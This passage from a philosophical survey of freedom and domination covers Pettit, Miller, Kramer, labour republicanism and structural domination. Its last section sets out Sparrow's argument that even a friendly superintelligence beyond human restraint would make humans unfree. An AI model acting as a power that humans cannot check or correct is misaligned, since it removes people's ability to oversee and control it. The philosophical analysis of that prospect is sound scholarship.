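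Calling poverty and disability forms of unfreedom may still have political effects. Brookes wants to do so partly because appeals to freedom persuade people, and a government that thought freedom had nothing to do with sight might leave Harry's operation to charity. This is a fair criticism of a theory like Berlin's, but it is weaker against Pettit's, in which protecting freedom already includes providing health care and resources.

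Van Parijs and Pettit disagree more substantially about how much to provide. Suppose everyone in the district can travel, make a living and look the others in the eye, and the council still has money to spend. Van Parijs wants the freest possible society, so he has a reason to keep expanding what people can do. Pettit's theory gives the council no such reason, because the district already meets his standard for free persons. He could raise the standard without calling anyone unfree, so this disagreement does not depend on the word "unfree" either.

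The priorities would differ too. Suppose the council can afford only one project. Rockfalls close the mountain road on ten days a year. A landowner may legally close the valley road whenever he likes, and does so about once a year. Equal numbers of people use each road. Anyone who counts only lost days will spend the money on the mountain road. Pettit thinks it even more important to protect people from control than to supply what they lack, so he has a reason to buy out the landowner, though presumably not at any price. Rainbolt, who counts both losses as unfreedom, would have to decide how many days of rockfall are as bad as a year of depending on the landowner. He would still have to decide this if he agreed to call Ada non-free.

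## Obstacles that people cause without intending them

Rockfalls and hostile landowners are easy to tell apart. Many obstacles fall between them, because someone causes them while trying to do something else. When the mill owner opens his sluice to turn his wheel, he drowns the farmer's ford, but he isn't trying to drown it. There are at least four ways of deciding whether she is then unfree to use the ford or merely unable to use it:

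- On the neutral test, any external obstacle makes her unfree, so it doesn't matter what the mill owner did or thought.
- On the causal test, she is unfree if she could have crossed but for something that another person did.
- On the responsibility test, she is unfree if some agent is morally responsible for the obstacle.
- On the intention test, she is unfree only if an agent imposed the obstacle intentionally.

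### Six closed doors

In *Constraints on Freedom* (1983), the political philosopher David Miller compared cases in which a man ends up shut in a room. Brookes lists Miller's verdicts beside those of Felix Oppenheim, who defended a causal test. The last column applies the intention test to the same cases. The man is unfree in all six cases on the neutral test.

| How the door came to be shut | Causal test (Oppenheim) | Responsibility test (Miller) | Intention test |
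|---|---|---|---|
| Someone pushes it shut in order to confine him | Unfree | Unfree | Unfree |
| Someone shuts it without checking whether anybody is inside | Unfree | Unfree | Unable |
| The wind shuts it, and the caretaker who should check the rooms at seven is out on a private errand | Unable | Unfree | Unable |
| The wind shuts it, and at half past six a passer-by who knows about the caretaker's round ignores the man's call | Unable | Unable | Unable |
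| The caretaker looks round the room and shuts the door, but the man has hidden in a cupboard | Unfree | Unable | Unable |
| The wind shuts it, nobody has the job of checking, and nobody is within earshot | Unable | Unable | Unable |

Oppenheim and Miller disagree about the two cases involving the caretaker's round. If the caretaker skips the round, he does nothing to the door, but Miller holds him responsible because checking the room was his job. If he shuts the man in after a proper search, he directly causes the confinement but has done everything that anyone could reasonably expect. The responsibility test therefore excludes some obstacles that people cause and includes some that they only fail to remove, so it is not simply a stricter version of the causal test.

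### How far back a cause can lie

Matthew Kramer has developed the causal test in most detail. On his account, a person is unfree to do something if she would otherwise be able to do it, but other people's actions, or their readiness to act, directly or indirectly prevent her. By this standard, the mill owner makes the farmer unfree, whatever he knew, because she could have waded across if he had left the sluice shut.

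This simplicity is the main attraction of the causal test. Huseynli points out in *Bivalent Social Freedom* that a libertarian and a socialist disagree about what people owe one another, so on Miller's account they will also disagree about who is free. They can still agree on a causal fact, such as whether somebody opened a sluice.

Nearly every obstacle has some human cause, which makes causation a difficult test of unfreedom. Miller imagines someone throwing away an apple seed. Over many years it grows into a tree, which causes a rockfall that traps a person in a cave. Miller thinks it ludicrous to say that the thrower made the trapped person unfree. Kramer accepts that conclusion and defends even more remote examples. Ronen Shnayderman, who favours a responsibility test, adds that by this reasoning a knife-maker helps to cause a cook's inability when she cuts herself. Oppenheim tries to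 avoid such results by giving less weight to longer causal chains, but he then has to specify when a chain is too long.

Kramer's answer is less absurd than it sounds, since he does not blame anyone for the apple seed. But it makes unfreedom depend on facts that hardly anyone would look into. A farmer whose road lies under fallen rocks would have to investigate the history of an apple tree before she knew whether she was unfree. G. A. Cohen found this kind of inquiry silly in the case of the missing car key. The causal test would also leave rather few natural limits, since many floods have a human cause upstream, such as a felled wood or a raised bank.

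Defenders of the responsibility test also ask why human causes should matter if responsibility does not, since a fallen tree stops a car as well as a barrier put up by workmen. Huseynli, who defends a causal view, replies that people are morally answerable for everything they do, including results they could not have foreseen. If the wind throws Pietro against a door and he shuts a man in, it would be natural for Pietro to apologise and for the man to say that he can't leave because of Pietro. People usually forgive such things so quickly that they don't notice there was anything to forgive.

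The example is awkward because a man whom the wind throws against a door has hardly *done* anything. It works better if Pietro shuts the door himself after a careful search. Even then, his apology may express only regret that he was involved, so it doesn't show that he owes anyone a justification.

### Responsibility without blame

Miller singles out human obstacles because they call for justification. When we call someone unfree, he says, we imply that somebody ought to justify the obstacle, though a good justification may be available. A person can therefore be morally responsible for an obstacle without being to blame for it. If a council closes a bridge for urgent repairs, it justifiably makes a farmer unfree to cross. Pettit would call her non-free rather than unfree, provided that the council is properly accountable to her and her neighbours.

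Huseynli notices that Miller uses two standards. Any action that obstructs someone intentionally or negligently makes her unfree, whether or not the agent had a duty to refrain. A failure to act makes her unfree only if the agent had a duty to prevent or remove the obstacle. This is why the caretaker on his errand makes her unfree but the passer-by does not.

Kristján Kristjánsson, in *Social Freedom* (1996), tried to find a single standard of responsibility for obstacles. On his account, an agent is responsible for not removing an obstacle if it is appropriate to ask the agent for a justification. Asking is appropriate if there is an objective and at least minimally plausible reason to expect a normal, reasonable person to remove the obstacle, even if other reasons could easily override that reason. He applies the same standard to obstacles that people create, since someone who creates an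 obstacle has also failed to suppress it.

One of Kristjánsson's examples is a child who has to leave a basketball game because her shoelaces are undone, while her father sits on the bench and doesn't help. We can reasonably ask him why. He may have a good answer, perhaps that she needs to learn to look after herself, but he has to give one. A slow driver who makes the commuter behind him a minute late for work doesn't have to justify himself. Kristjánsson also thinks that the Icelandic government is answerable if it doesn't help poor people in Ethiopia, because there is always at least a minimally good reason to help people whose lives are in danger.

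That last example shows how much the test depends on moral beliefs. Huseynli asks why Iceland should have to answer for a drought it did not cause. Many people would say that a rich country obviously should, but others would disagree, and the two groups would then differ on whether the Ethiopians are unfree. Even people who are sympathetic to the idea of responsibility disagree about small cases. Suppose a woman whistles in the park and her new dog reacts by attacking a passer-by. Its previous owners never told her how it reacts to whistling. Shnayderman thinks she is responsible for the whistling but not for the attack. Huseynli thinks she is responsible for both, since everyone knows that dogs can be dangerous.

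Kristjánsson accepts that what people can reasonably expect also varies with time and place. Some of this variation is harmless. A doctor could be held responsible for not prescribing a cure for tuberculosis in the 1990s, but not in the 1930s, when there was no cure. But Kristjánsson treats differences in moral customs in much the same way. If one valley expects its officials to clear fallen trees from fords and the next valley doesn't, a farmer could be unfree to cross in the first valley and merely unable to cross in the second, even if the trees in the way are identical. It is reasonable to say that only the first valley's officials have broken a local understanding, but much less reasonable to say that a valley could reduce unfreedom by getting everyone used to official neglect.

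Kristjánsson can answer that he means objective reasons, not whatever the neighbours expect, so the second valley's officials may be answerable after all. But then he needs an account of which reasons are objective, and the dispute between the libertarian and the socialist starts again.

### Leaving an obstacle in place

Shnayderman accepts that moral responsibility matters but holds that only actions can make people unfree. He imagines a man alone on an island who can't climb the coconut trees and is close to starving. A second man arrives who can climb but refuses to. Shnayderman says the refusal changes neither the trees nor the first man's abilities, so it can't turn his inability into unfreedom.

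Brookes finds this implausible, because the arrival of someone who could easily help changes the hungry man's situation. He now has someone to appeal to, and if he gets no coconuts the next day, that is partly because someone decided not to fetch them. It is harder to say whether this is enough to make him unfree. A republican would also notice that the man who can climb now has a great deal of power over the man who can't, especially if the climber decides each morning whether to share.

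Huseynli and Kramer give good reasons not to count every omission as a source of unfreedom. Huseynli compares a government that confiscates someone's working Mars rocket with a government that never paid for anyone to build one. It seems wrong to say that people are unfree to visit Mars in both cases. Kramer worries that if omissions count, almost every inability will count as an unfreedom, since enough effort and money could remove many obstacles.

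But ignoring omissions also causes problems, as Peter Morriss shows with a joke about one of Kramer's readers. A boulder has trapped a man in a cave, and a stranger who could move it asks how it got there. Told that it fell naturally, the stranger says he is strongly committed to preventing unfreedom but not mere inability, and walks away. But by leaving, he seems to make the man unfree, so he ought to come back. Once he is back, the man seems merely unable again, and the stranger can leave. The man presumably wants the boulder moved whether he is unfree or merely unable. Morriss is criticizing the assumption that unfreedom always matters more than inability.

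Miller's condition about duties handles many of these cases fairly well. The caretaker has a duty to check the rooms, and no government has a duty to send people to Mars. But the condition requires us to know people's duties before we can say who is free.

### Why Pettit wanted intention

The intention test avoids most of these questions. Friedrich Hayek, the Austrian economist, held that if someone obstructs me without meaning to make me do anything, he affects my freedom no more than a natural calamity does. Patrick Day, who held a similar view, imagined an employer who locks up for the night, forgetting that his secretary is still at work. He is mortified when he finds out and offers to make it up to her, and she forgives him. If he had locked her in on purpose because he thought she was slacking, she would have been furious. Day concluded that only the deliberate employer violates her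 right to liberty.

The secretary's feelings are poor evidence for this. Miller compares a law that forbids people to leave the country with a law that makes them repay the cost of their training, which they can do only by staying. He says he might be angrier at incompetent legislators who never foresaw the effect than at sincere ones who intended it. Huseynli observes something similar about injuries. A soldier in an unjust invasion may not resent the enemy who deliberately shoots him, whereas a hunter may resent the careless friend who shoots him by accident.

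Kramer objects to the intention test with a case in which someone locks a room to confine one person, without knowing that a second person is also inside. On that test, only the first person is unfree to leave, even though the same act locked both of them in.

Pettit nevertheless required interference to be more or less intentional in *Republicanism* (1997). His distinction between protecting people against one another and protecting them against chance separates the mill owner from the weather, but it doesn't settle how to classify a mill owner who is only careless. Courts, fines and warning signs can protect farmers against careless millers as well as spiteful ones. Beaumont reads the 1997 book as covering negligence too.

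The idea of domination itself provides a better reason for some such requirement. To dominate the farmer, someone must be able to interfere *at will*, meaning that it must be up to him whether he does. A man who trips and lands in her path has not decided whether she can pass. But the mill owner who knows how his water affects the ford decides whether she can cross every time he adjusts the sluice, even if her crossing plays no part in his reasons. So knowledge of the effect matters more to the theory than an intention to obstruct.

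In 2026 Pettit requires only that a person interfere knowingly, which fits this better, though he says so in a footnote and doesn't defend it there. A person can now interfere without aiming to obstruct anyone. But the man who shuts a door without looking no longer interferes, though he seems to on the 1997 standard as Beaumont reads it.

### The Indifferent Dictator

*Freedom under an Indifferent Dictator* (Hindriks 2016) makes the most direct attack on the intention test, using two imaginary rulers. An Indifferent Dictator buys up all the vitamins for her own household and doesn't care that other people fall ill, while an Evil Dictator buys them up in order to make people ill. Their subjects lose the same option and suffer the same illnesses, but on the intention test only the Evil Dictator makes her subjects unfree.

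Hindriks accepts Berlin's point that intentional restrictions show ill will, and so are disrespectful, but he argues that restrictions due to indifference are disrespectful too. His argument might go like this:

1. The reason to treat some obstacles as unfreedom, and not as mere inability, is that they show a lack of respect for the people they obstruct.
2. Someone who restricts others out of ill will shows a lack of respect for them.
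3. Someone who could take others into account, and restricts them because she doesn't care what happens to them, also shows a lack of respect.
4. So both kinds of restriction make people unfree.
5. The intention test excludes the second kind. The responsibility test includes both, because people can hold the indifferent agent morally responsible as well.

The third step seems right because the Indifferent Dictator, unlike a drought, does have an attitude to her subjects. She could have left some vitamins for other people, but she decided that their health did not justify giving up a few packets. Her subjects are ill, and they also have much the same complaint as people who serve someone for years and find that he never learned their names.

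The fifth step is more doubtful, because people can be responsible for restrictions that show no disrespect. Suppose a third ruler buys up the vitamins because her daughter will die without them. She regrets the effect on everyone else and would share if she could. She is responsible in Miller's sense, since her subjects can demand a justification, yet she may still respect them. The argument from respect shows that the intention test is too narrow, but not that every restriction for which someone is responsible makes people unfree.

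A defender of the responsibility test could say that respecting people partly means being willing to justify oneself to them when one obstructs them. The sorry ruler owes her subjects a justification, and calling them unfree acknowledges this. This is plausible, but it weakens the connection with Berlin, because people would then count as unfree whenever they are owed a justification, even if they have already been given a good one.

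Someone could also defend the intention test without appealing to respect. Keith Dowding and Martin van Hees cite Berlin's observation that people should not be able to gain freedom by changing their preferences, and argue that it favours explaining freedom in terms of intentionality. Hindriks rejects their argument. The observation might not favour either side, as the vitamins example suggests. A subject who loses interest in vitamins gains no freedom under either the Evil Dictator or the Indifferent Dictator. We can get both results by counting every option a person has, whatever she prefers, which leaves open whether someone must intend a restriction for it to make her unfree.

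Defenders of the intention test could also say that the Indifferent Dictator does make people ill intentionally. Ordinary usage gives this some support. In an experiment, Joshua Knobe (2003) told people about a company chairman who starts a programme purely for profit, saying that he doesn't care about its effect on the environment. When the programme harmed the environment, 82 per cent said that he harmed it intentionally, but when it helped the environment, only 23 per cent said that he helped it intentionally. If the dictator's subjects talk in the same way, they will say that she restricts them on purpose. But then whether a restriction is intentional depends on whether it is bad, so the intention test relies on the moral judgments that it seemed to avoid.

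For Pettit, the two dictators are alike in what matters most, since both know they are removing an option and can do it whenever they like. He would also object to a kind ruler who could buy up the vitamins but never does. Like the landowner who leaves his bridge open, she shows neither ill will nor indifference, so the argument from respect doesn't apply to her.

His knowledge requirement may count too many acts as interference, though. A customer who buys the last packet of vitamins in a shop often knows that the next customer will go without, but it would be strange to say that she interferes with him in any sense that matters to politics. Pettit can reply that one purchase gives her no lasting power over anyone, unlike the dictator, who can empty the shops every week, and that not every dominated choice makes someone an unfree person.

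### Means and side effects

A person can intentionally restrict others without bearing them ill will. Suppose that the Indifferent Dictator closes a road so that she can drive to her summer house without traffic. She wants only convenience and has nothing against the carters who normally use the road. But she does intend to keep them off it, because an empty road is her means to a quick journey. The carters are therefore unfree even on the intention test. Anyone who defends that test on the ground that intentional restrictions show ill will has to explain why this one counts.

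One way to tell a means from a side effect is to ask whether the agent's plan would fail without the restriction. If the carters got past the guards, the dictator would be stuck behind them and her plan would fail, so stopping them is a means. Her subjects' vitamin shortage is a side effect, because her household would still have its supply if a ship brought fresh vitamins for everyone else, whereas the Evil Dictator would be disappointed by the ship.

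Whether the Indifferent Dictator intends to remove an option depends on how we describe the option. Like any buyer, she intends to keep these particular packets from other people, since her household can't swallow them otherwise, but she doesn't intend to leave other people without vitamins. A defender of the intention test therefore has to decide whether her subjects have lost the option of buying these packets or the option of buying vitamins. They surely care about the second.

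The difference between means and side effects can also seem very slight to the people affected. Huseynli imagines a driver who stops at a green light on a single-track road to get out and admire the view. He knows he is holding up everyone behind him, but their delay does not help him see the scenery. On the intention test, the drivers behind him are merely unable to move, whereas the carters are unfree. Yet both groups are waiting because someone put a small pleasure ahead of their journeys.

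Foreseen side effects like this one differ from unforeseen ones. A security guard who locks a classroom that he assumes is empty intends to lock the door, but not to confine the student inside. He is negligent if he could have looked through the window, but probably not if the student had hidden under the floor. The mill owner, likewise, might have foreseen the effect of his actions, negligently failed to foresee it, or failed to foresee it without being negligent. There are also different possibilities for the official who leaves a natural obstacle in place, such as a tree that a storm drops across the farmer's ford.

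| What happens at the ford | Neutral test | Causal test | Responsibility test | Intention test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mill owner drowns it to keep carts off his bank | Unfree | Unfree | Unfree | Unfree |
| He wants the water for his wheel and knows that it will drown the ford | Unfree | Unfree | Unfree | Unable |
| He doesn't know, but could easily have found out | Unfree | Unfree | Unfree | Unable |
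| He doesn't know, and nobody could have expected him to | Unfree | Unfree | Unable | Unable |
| An official whose job is to clear fallen trees forgets about this one | Unfree | Unable | Unfree | Unable |
| She remembers it, but leaves it there to keep the farmer at home | Unfree | Unable | Unfree | Unable, unless leaving a tree can count as imposing it |
| An official from another district, with no duty to clear it, rides past | Unfree | Unable | Unable for Miller, possibly unfree for Kristjánsson | Unable |

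The causal column follows Kramer and Oppenheim in leaving out omissions. The causal test therefore counts the innocent mill owner as a source of unfreedom but, oddly, not the spiteful official, who gets what she wants by doing nothing. The intention test has trouble with her too, because she has all the ill will Berlin could require, but a storm put the tree there. It is hard to believe that she would make the farmer unfree by dragging a tree into the ford but not by deliberately refusing to move one that it is her job to move.

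Pettit's verdicts don't match any of the columns. Whether the mill owner interferes depends on what he knows, so he doesn't interfere if he is ignorant, even if his ignorance is his own fault. For Pettit, the official's case would depend on whether anyone can make her do her job. If the farmer can go to court and have the tree cleared within a week, the official has little power over the farmer. If the official clears trees only for people she likes, the farmer has to keep her happy. This seems a fairly clear case of domination, provided that withholding help to which someone is entitled can count as interference.

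Requiring knowledge also has the odd result that the farmer can give the mill owner power over her by complaining. Suppose he has never heard of the ford, though he could have asked anyone in the village. On the responsibility test, he is already making her unfree, and she has every reason to tell him so. For Pettit, he is only a hazard until she tells him, but once he knows, he can decide whether she crosses. She should probably tell him anyway, since he may be a considerate man who never thought about it, but she would be wise to find out first whether the village can make him keep the sluice shut on market days.

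## Markets, norms and other obstacles with no single agent behind them

A village that wants its ford back can talk to the mill owner, but with many obstacles there is nobody to talk to. Suppose two hundred households along the river each dig a ditch to water a garden. No single ditch lowers the river noticeably, but together they leave too little water for the ferry. Nobody intended this, and no household could bring the ferry back by filling in its own ditch. Prices, rents and customs often come about in the same way, and they can close off far more options than the loss of a ferry does.

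In John Steinbeck's novel *The Grapes of Wrath* (1939), a tractor driver is about to knock down a tenant farmer's house, and the tenant wants to know whom he should shoot. The driver takes orders from the bank and the bank takes orders from the East, so the driver thinks there may be nobody to shoot. The tenant replies that this is still "not like lightning or earthquakes", because people made it and can change it. In *Nobody to Shoot* (2012), Steven Lukes and Clarissa Hayward disagree about such cases. Lukes thinks that only actors have power, and only if others can reasonably hold them responsible for limiting someone's freedom. Hayward thinks that a study of power should also cover social structures that limit freedom, if the limits are significant, unequal and possible to remedy.

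### Property as a kind of environment

Pettit is closer to Lukes. In *Freedom in the Market* (2006), he argues that a property system can resemble a natural environment. Countless people have bought, sold, inherited and adjusted to one another over generations, and nobody planned who would end up with what. The result limits what people can do, as a mountain range does, and they may have good reason to complain about it. It therefore conditions their freedom, but it does not compromise their freedom if there is no will behind it.

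The comparison holds only if the pattern of ownership is the cumulative, unintended effect of people's adjustments to one another. If a few families rigged the rules to keep everyone else landless, the landless would be subject to those families. Ownership also must not give some people the power to interfere with others at will. Great differences in wealth can give them that power, and Pettit would have the state limit those differences. Similarly, he holds that hiring and selling don't in themselves dominate anyone, provided that neither side has much more bargaining power than the other.

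Pettit has since extended the comparison to the state. In *A Dialogue on Republicanism* (2021), he replies to the philosopher Chrysostomos Mantzavinos, who had found an important gap in what republicans say about markets. Pettit argues that because nobody can now escape the state, it conditions people's lives "in the way that gravity conditions their existence", and that it dominates them only if they lack control over how it uses its power.

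Libertarians draw a stronger conclusion from a similar comparison. Robert Nozick held that a choice is voluntary if the alternatives are limited only by facts of nature and other people acting within their rights. He imagined twenty-six men and twenty-six women who all want to marry and agree on how desirable each potential spouse is. The most desirable couple pair off, then the next, until the last man and the last woman can marry only each other or nobody. Nozick thought these two still marry voluntarily, and he said the same of a worker who must take a job or starve.

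Pettit rejects the conclusion about the worker. A market contract can let one party dominate the other, even if both entered it willingly. So even if the distribution of property is an impersonal limit on choice, like the weather, an employer is an agent who can dominate the worker.

### The worker who can choose her master

Many members of the Knights of Labor, an American workers' movement that peaked in the 1880s, called wage labour a kind of slavery, although every worker had a legal right to quit. George McNeill, one of the movement's leaders, wrote that workers "assent but they do not consent". Gourevitch (2013), in *Labor Republicanism and the Transformation of Work*, calls such people "labor republicans" and defends their view that cooperatives should replace wage labour.

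Their argument might go as follows. Suppose that Cora lives in a valley with ten cloth mills.

1. Cora has no land, tools or savings, so she can support herself only by using things that other people own.
2. The owners will let her use them only if she works under their direction. She therefore has to work for one of the ten mills, though she can choose which.
3. Nature does not explain this. The valley has plenty of looms, and what stops Cora from using one on her own terms is a set of property rules that people enforce and could change.
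4. Inside each mill, the owner can fine her, change her hours or dismiss her more or less at will.
5. Someone who has no reasonable alternative to putting herself in somebody's power is unfree, even if she can choose whose power it will be. If the law let a slave pick a new master every New Year's Day, he would still be a slave.
6. So Cora is unfree, although none of the ten owners forces her to work for him.

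Pettit's best reply concerns the fourth step. In *Freedom in the Market*, he says that in a well-functioning labour market nobody would depend on any particular master, because she could work for someone else. If Cora can leave one mill on Monday and start at another on Tuesday, an owner who fines her on a whim will lose a worker, whereas the slave has to put up with his master until New Year's Day.

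The strength of this reply depends on what it costs Cora to leave. Let w be her weekly wage, t the number of weeks she needs to find another job, and b the share of her wage that insurance or a basic income would replace in the meantime. Leaving costs her t × w × (1 − b). If she needs six weeks and has no other income, she loses six weeks' wages by leaving, so an owner can treat her quite badly before she would rather go. An income that replaced two-thirds of her wage would cut this loss to two weeks' wages. If she could find a new job in half a week, she would lose only half a week's wages even without any other income.

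Pettit gives the example of a worker without a union who, when unemployment is high, puts up with behaviour he would normally object to. His employer dominates him without having to say "Do this or I fire you". Pettit wants the state to regulate markets to guard against such dangers, and he says that republican theory might support a universal basic income.

A basic income that Cora could live on would also defeat the second step, since she would no longer need any job. But Gourevitch thinks that being able to refuse a job is not enough, and that republicans should also care about who controls productive assets and how people organise the workplace. Even with a basic income, Cora might have to accept an owner's orders if she wanted to weave. That may be a good reason to prefer cooperatives, but it is a much weaker reason to call her unfree, because she can now refuse all ten owners and still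 eat, which the slave could not do.

G. A. Cohen raised a different problem for the second step. Many workers could, with enough effort, save up and open a shop, so they don't strictly have to work for somebody. Cohen compares them to ten people in a locked room with a single key that any of them can reach but that will let only one person out. Each is free to leave as long as none of the others does, but they suffer what he calls collective unfreedom, because they can't all leave.

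This is a good answer to a politician who tells a million mill workers to open shops, but it does less to show that any particular worker is unfree. In his latest paper, Pettit is willing to assume that if the domination of a group matters, it matters because of what it does to the members. Cohen would then have to explain what is wrong for a person who could easily reach the key. The argument about Cora works best if she has no realistic chance of opening a shop, which was probably true of most mill workers.

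### Before anyone hires her

Pettit accepts more of the argument than his comparison with the natural environment suggests. In the Handbook chapter, he says that sources of structural domination, such as arrangements that favour employers in bargaining, "facilitate or program for" domination by agents. The word "program" comes from his earlier work with Frank Jackson on explanation, which discusses a closed flask that cracks when the water inside it boils. A particular molecule broke the glass, but if it had missed, another would have broken it. The temperature of the water ensured that some molecule would break the glass, although the temperature did not itself strike it.

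Similarly, high unemployment and a lack of savings more or less ensure that one of the ten owners will dominate Cora, but they don't determine which one. That owner, rather than the economic conditions, dominates her, just as the molecules do the striking.

Pettit and Gourevitch therefore disagree mostly about Cora's position before she has a job. Gourevitch can say that she is already unfree because she has to submit to somebody. Pettit would say that she is exposed to domination but that nobody dominates her yet. But she may already have reason to be polite to ten owners and to keep quiet about her politics. Pettit could admit this without giving up his definition, since someone with reason to be so deferential seems to fail the eyeball test and so to lack the status of a free person. He would have to attribute her lack of status to the power owners will have over her once they hire her,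 however, because refusing someone a job does not seem to be interference.

### A mugger, and people who let him get away with it

In *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, Gädeke (2020) restricts domination to power that social structures sustain. This restriction is meant to solve a puzzle about a mugger with a gun in a park. If the ability to interfere is enough for domination, the mugger seems to dominate everyone he could shoot, including a sunbather who hasn't noticed him. But if he dominates only the person he points the gun at, domination depends on what he does and becomes hard to distinguish from interference. Pettit requires a dominator to know about his power, which narrows the first answer to people the mugger has noticed, but Gädeke thinks the difficulty remains.

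Her solution is to ask what would happen if someone came along. In a society that protects everyone equally, a passer-by would stop the mugger or call the police, and a court would punish him. His power depends on a lucky opportunity, so he is a physical threat to people in the park but does not dominate them. If the society instead tolerates the mugging of women, a passer-by shrugs, and the police tell the victim that she shouldn't have been out. The same man with the same gun then dominates the women he has noticed but not the men, whom he could shoot just as easily.

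Gädeke calls the passer-by and the police "peripheral agents". The mugger could not have lasting power over the woman without them, though they don't dominate her themselves. So someone can dominate others without having done anything to gain the power or wanting to keep it. A husband in a sexist society has power over his wife because of his position, even if he regrets it.

Gädeke's account also covers people who have no particular master. Suppose custom in the farmer's district bars women from bargaining at the cattle market, so buyers will deal with her only if a man speaks for her. If her brother does this, she depends on his goodwill. If she has no brother and stays at home, no particular person has power over her, and Pettit would say she only risks domination. In Gädeke's view, she already suffers "systemic domination", because the custom denies her equal standing and she has no way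 to claim it.

This seems to describe the farmer who stays at home better than saying that she is at risk, since the custom has already deprived her of a livelihood. But Gädeke's account also implies, less plausibly, that a man with a gun at his head in a well-policed park is not dominated. Gädeke says that the mugger reduces the man's freedom of choice but leaves his status as a free person intact, because the authorities will take his side. She accepts this result because, she argues, a theory that treats all muggings alike can't distinguish ordinary crime from racism or sexism.

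She still agrees with Pettit that structures have no power of their own. In her view, systemic domination consists in what many people do every day to keep the norms going, and "it is not the system as such that has power".

### Taking orders from a price

William Clare Roberts comes closer to saying that the market itself dominates people. In *Marx's Inferno* (2017), he reads Marx's *Capital* as a work of republican theory. On his reading, people who live by selling things depend on a vast number of decisions that other buyers and sellers make and that they cannot control or challenge. In an interview with C. J. Polychroniou, he says that this impersonal domination "mediates and transforms" the other kinds people suffer and makes capitalist exploitation quite unlike older kinds of exploitation.

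A feudal lord could choose to demand less from his peasants, but a mill owner who pays more than his competitors may go bankrupt. This is awkward for Pettit, because the fiercer the competition, the less Cora's wages and hours depend on the owner's will. Competition could therefore free her from his power over them without shortening her working day.

Pettit can accept this result. With a price rather than a master limiting her choices, Cora doesn't have to flatter anyone or worry about having offended them. For many people that would be a real improvement. She is still poor and tired, and the state should do something about it, but her trouble is now more like the hardship caused by a bad harvest.

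Roberts can reply that prices, unlike harvests, depend on other people's choices. But this can't be enough for domination. The last man in Nozick's example also depends on choices he could not control, since twenty-five women preferred someone else. It would be absurd to say that they dominated him by marrying as they liked. In the same way, people who stop buying Cora's cloth are deciding what to do with their own money. If that were domination, every seller would be dominated by their customers.

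Pettit uses his comparison with unplanned changes in language to answer a different reason for calling structures dominating, which is that people ought to take control of any impersonal force that constrains them. He likens this view to Freud's aim for psychoanalysis, "where there was an It, there shall be an I". He does not think that Gourevitch or Roberts clearly endorses this view.

Gädeke points out that a language usually doesn't empower some speakers at the expense of others, and that anyone who speaks it can help to change it. A dying language would be a harder example. Suppose families in a valley start raising their children in the language of the nearest town because the jobs are there. Eventually an old woman who speaks only the valley's language can't talk to her doctor. Nobody decided this, and it would be odd to say that the other families dominate her. But if her nephew is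 the only interpreter, she has to stay on good terms with him.

So even a serious loss from unplanned change fits Pettit's account quite well. The loss conditions the old woman's freedom and puts her at risk of domination by a particular person. But the example involves no enforcement, since no constable came to stop her from speaking her own language, whereas one will come if Cora takes a loom.

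### When people could change the arrangement

Pettit's view of property makes his comparison with nature harder to defend. According to an essay on the University of Oxford's politics blog, libertarians see ownership as a natural relationship that rules protect, while republicans think nobody owns anything without law, even if that law is only informal custom. Pettit says much the same in his reply to Mantzavinos, where he holds that property starts with conventions and norms but needs a state to define it sharply, settle disputes and adapt it to new circumstances. The comparison with nature would therefore be easier for a libertarian to make.

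Robert Reamer, a political economist at King's College London, objects to treating markets as abstract, impersonal mechanisms. He argues that politics can shape them in many ways. At a cattle market, for instance, somebody decides who may have a stall, whether bids are public, and whether a bankrupt farmer can keep her plough. People therefore choose many of the rules that affect the price of a cow, even though nobody chooses the price itself.

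The history of English weaving shows how an unplanned obstacle can become a matter for decision. In the early nineteenth century, war and a surplus of weavers drove down handloom weavers' earnings. Nobody seems to have planned this. But weavers petitioned Parliament, for which very few of them could vote, to set a minimum wage, and in 1808 the House of Commons refused. Parliament had already passed laws in 1799 and 1800 against workers who combined to demand higher pay. After that, it is hard to compare the weavers' low pay to bad weather, because Parliament had considered a remedy and rejected it, and was ready to punish weavers who joined together to raise their own pay.

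In discussing a place without law, where the strong dominate the weak, Gädeke comes close to saying that any obstacle makes people unfree if they could collectively remove it. She counts the strong as having social power partly because people could end it by setting up institutions. But this may mean only that things would change if enough people acted together, even if they have no way of deciding to do so. Pettit can reply that such people are not yet an agent, as he says of groups that might form but have not.

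The example of the two hundred ditches shows what difference an agent makes. If the households have no common institutions, the farmer has lost her ferry to something very like a drought. Suppose instead that a council enforces the right to dig ditches and could limit it. If only garden owners can vote for the council, they control whether the ferry runs. The farmer is then unfree to cross, although the water is no lower than before. She doesn't have to show that failing to help her counts as interference, because the council's constable will stop her if she tries to fill in a ditch.

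If everyone in the valley has an equal share in controlling the council, and it decides that gardens matter more than the ferry, Pettit would call her non-free. The reason is now that she has lost a fair vote, rather than that the ditches resemble nature, and the council's decision conditions her freedom as a fair speed limit does. The relevant standard is what Pettit calls the "tough-luck test", under which people on the losing side should have reason to think that a decision went against them by bad luck, and not because those in power were hostile or indifferent to them.

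The analogy with nature holds for unplanned obstacles that no existing body can change. It may hold fairly well for the world price of wheat, which no single government controls. The analogy mostly fails within a state that makes and enforces property law, so Pettit has to defend the system there by showing that citizens share control over it. That defence is much more demanding because it depends on how institutions such as a local council actually work. If a farmer is the only person who lives across a river, she may lose every council vote about the ferry for twenty years, and she could then reasonably doubt that her losses were all bad luck.

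## Whether a friendly superintelligence would be a master

A council that shuts down a ferry has to reckon with voters, courts and neighbours who may refuse to obey it. A superintelligence, meaning an artificial intelligence far more capable than humans at planning and acting in nearly every domain, might not have to reckon with anyone. Many people who worry about this hope to make such a system "friendly", so that it looks after human interests even if humans can no longer restrain it. In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) argues that humans would be unfree even if this succeeded.

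### The pets of kind owners

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, starts from a remark that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, made in 1970. Minsky warned that humans might never regain control from computers once they had lost it, and that with luck the computers would treat them as pets. Sparrow applies Pettit's 1997 account of domination to this prospect, roughly as follows:

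1. People are free only if no other agent can interfere in their choices arbitrarily, that is, without anything forcing it to take account of their interests and opinions.
2. A superintelligence could interfere in human choices in this way, because humans could not stop it.
3. Friendliness would make it less inclined to interfere arbitrarily, but would leave it able to.
4. So even a friendly superintelligence would make humans unfree.
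5. Anyone who thinks that AI research might produce a superintelligence therefore has a strong reason to halt it.

The first four steps repeat the republican argument about the gentle slave master. The comparison with pets helps because most people picture a slave as suffering, whereas a much-loved dog may have the run of the house and excellent medical care. If something is still wrong with the dog's position, its treatment can't be the reason. Sparrow says the problem is that the dog runs and plays only at its owner's pleasure. He also expects humans to behave like pets, working to please the machine in case it turns against them.

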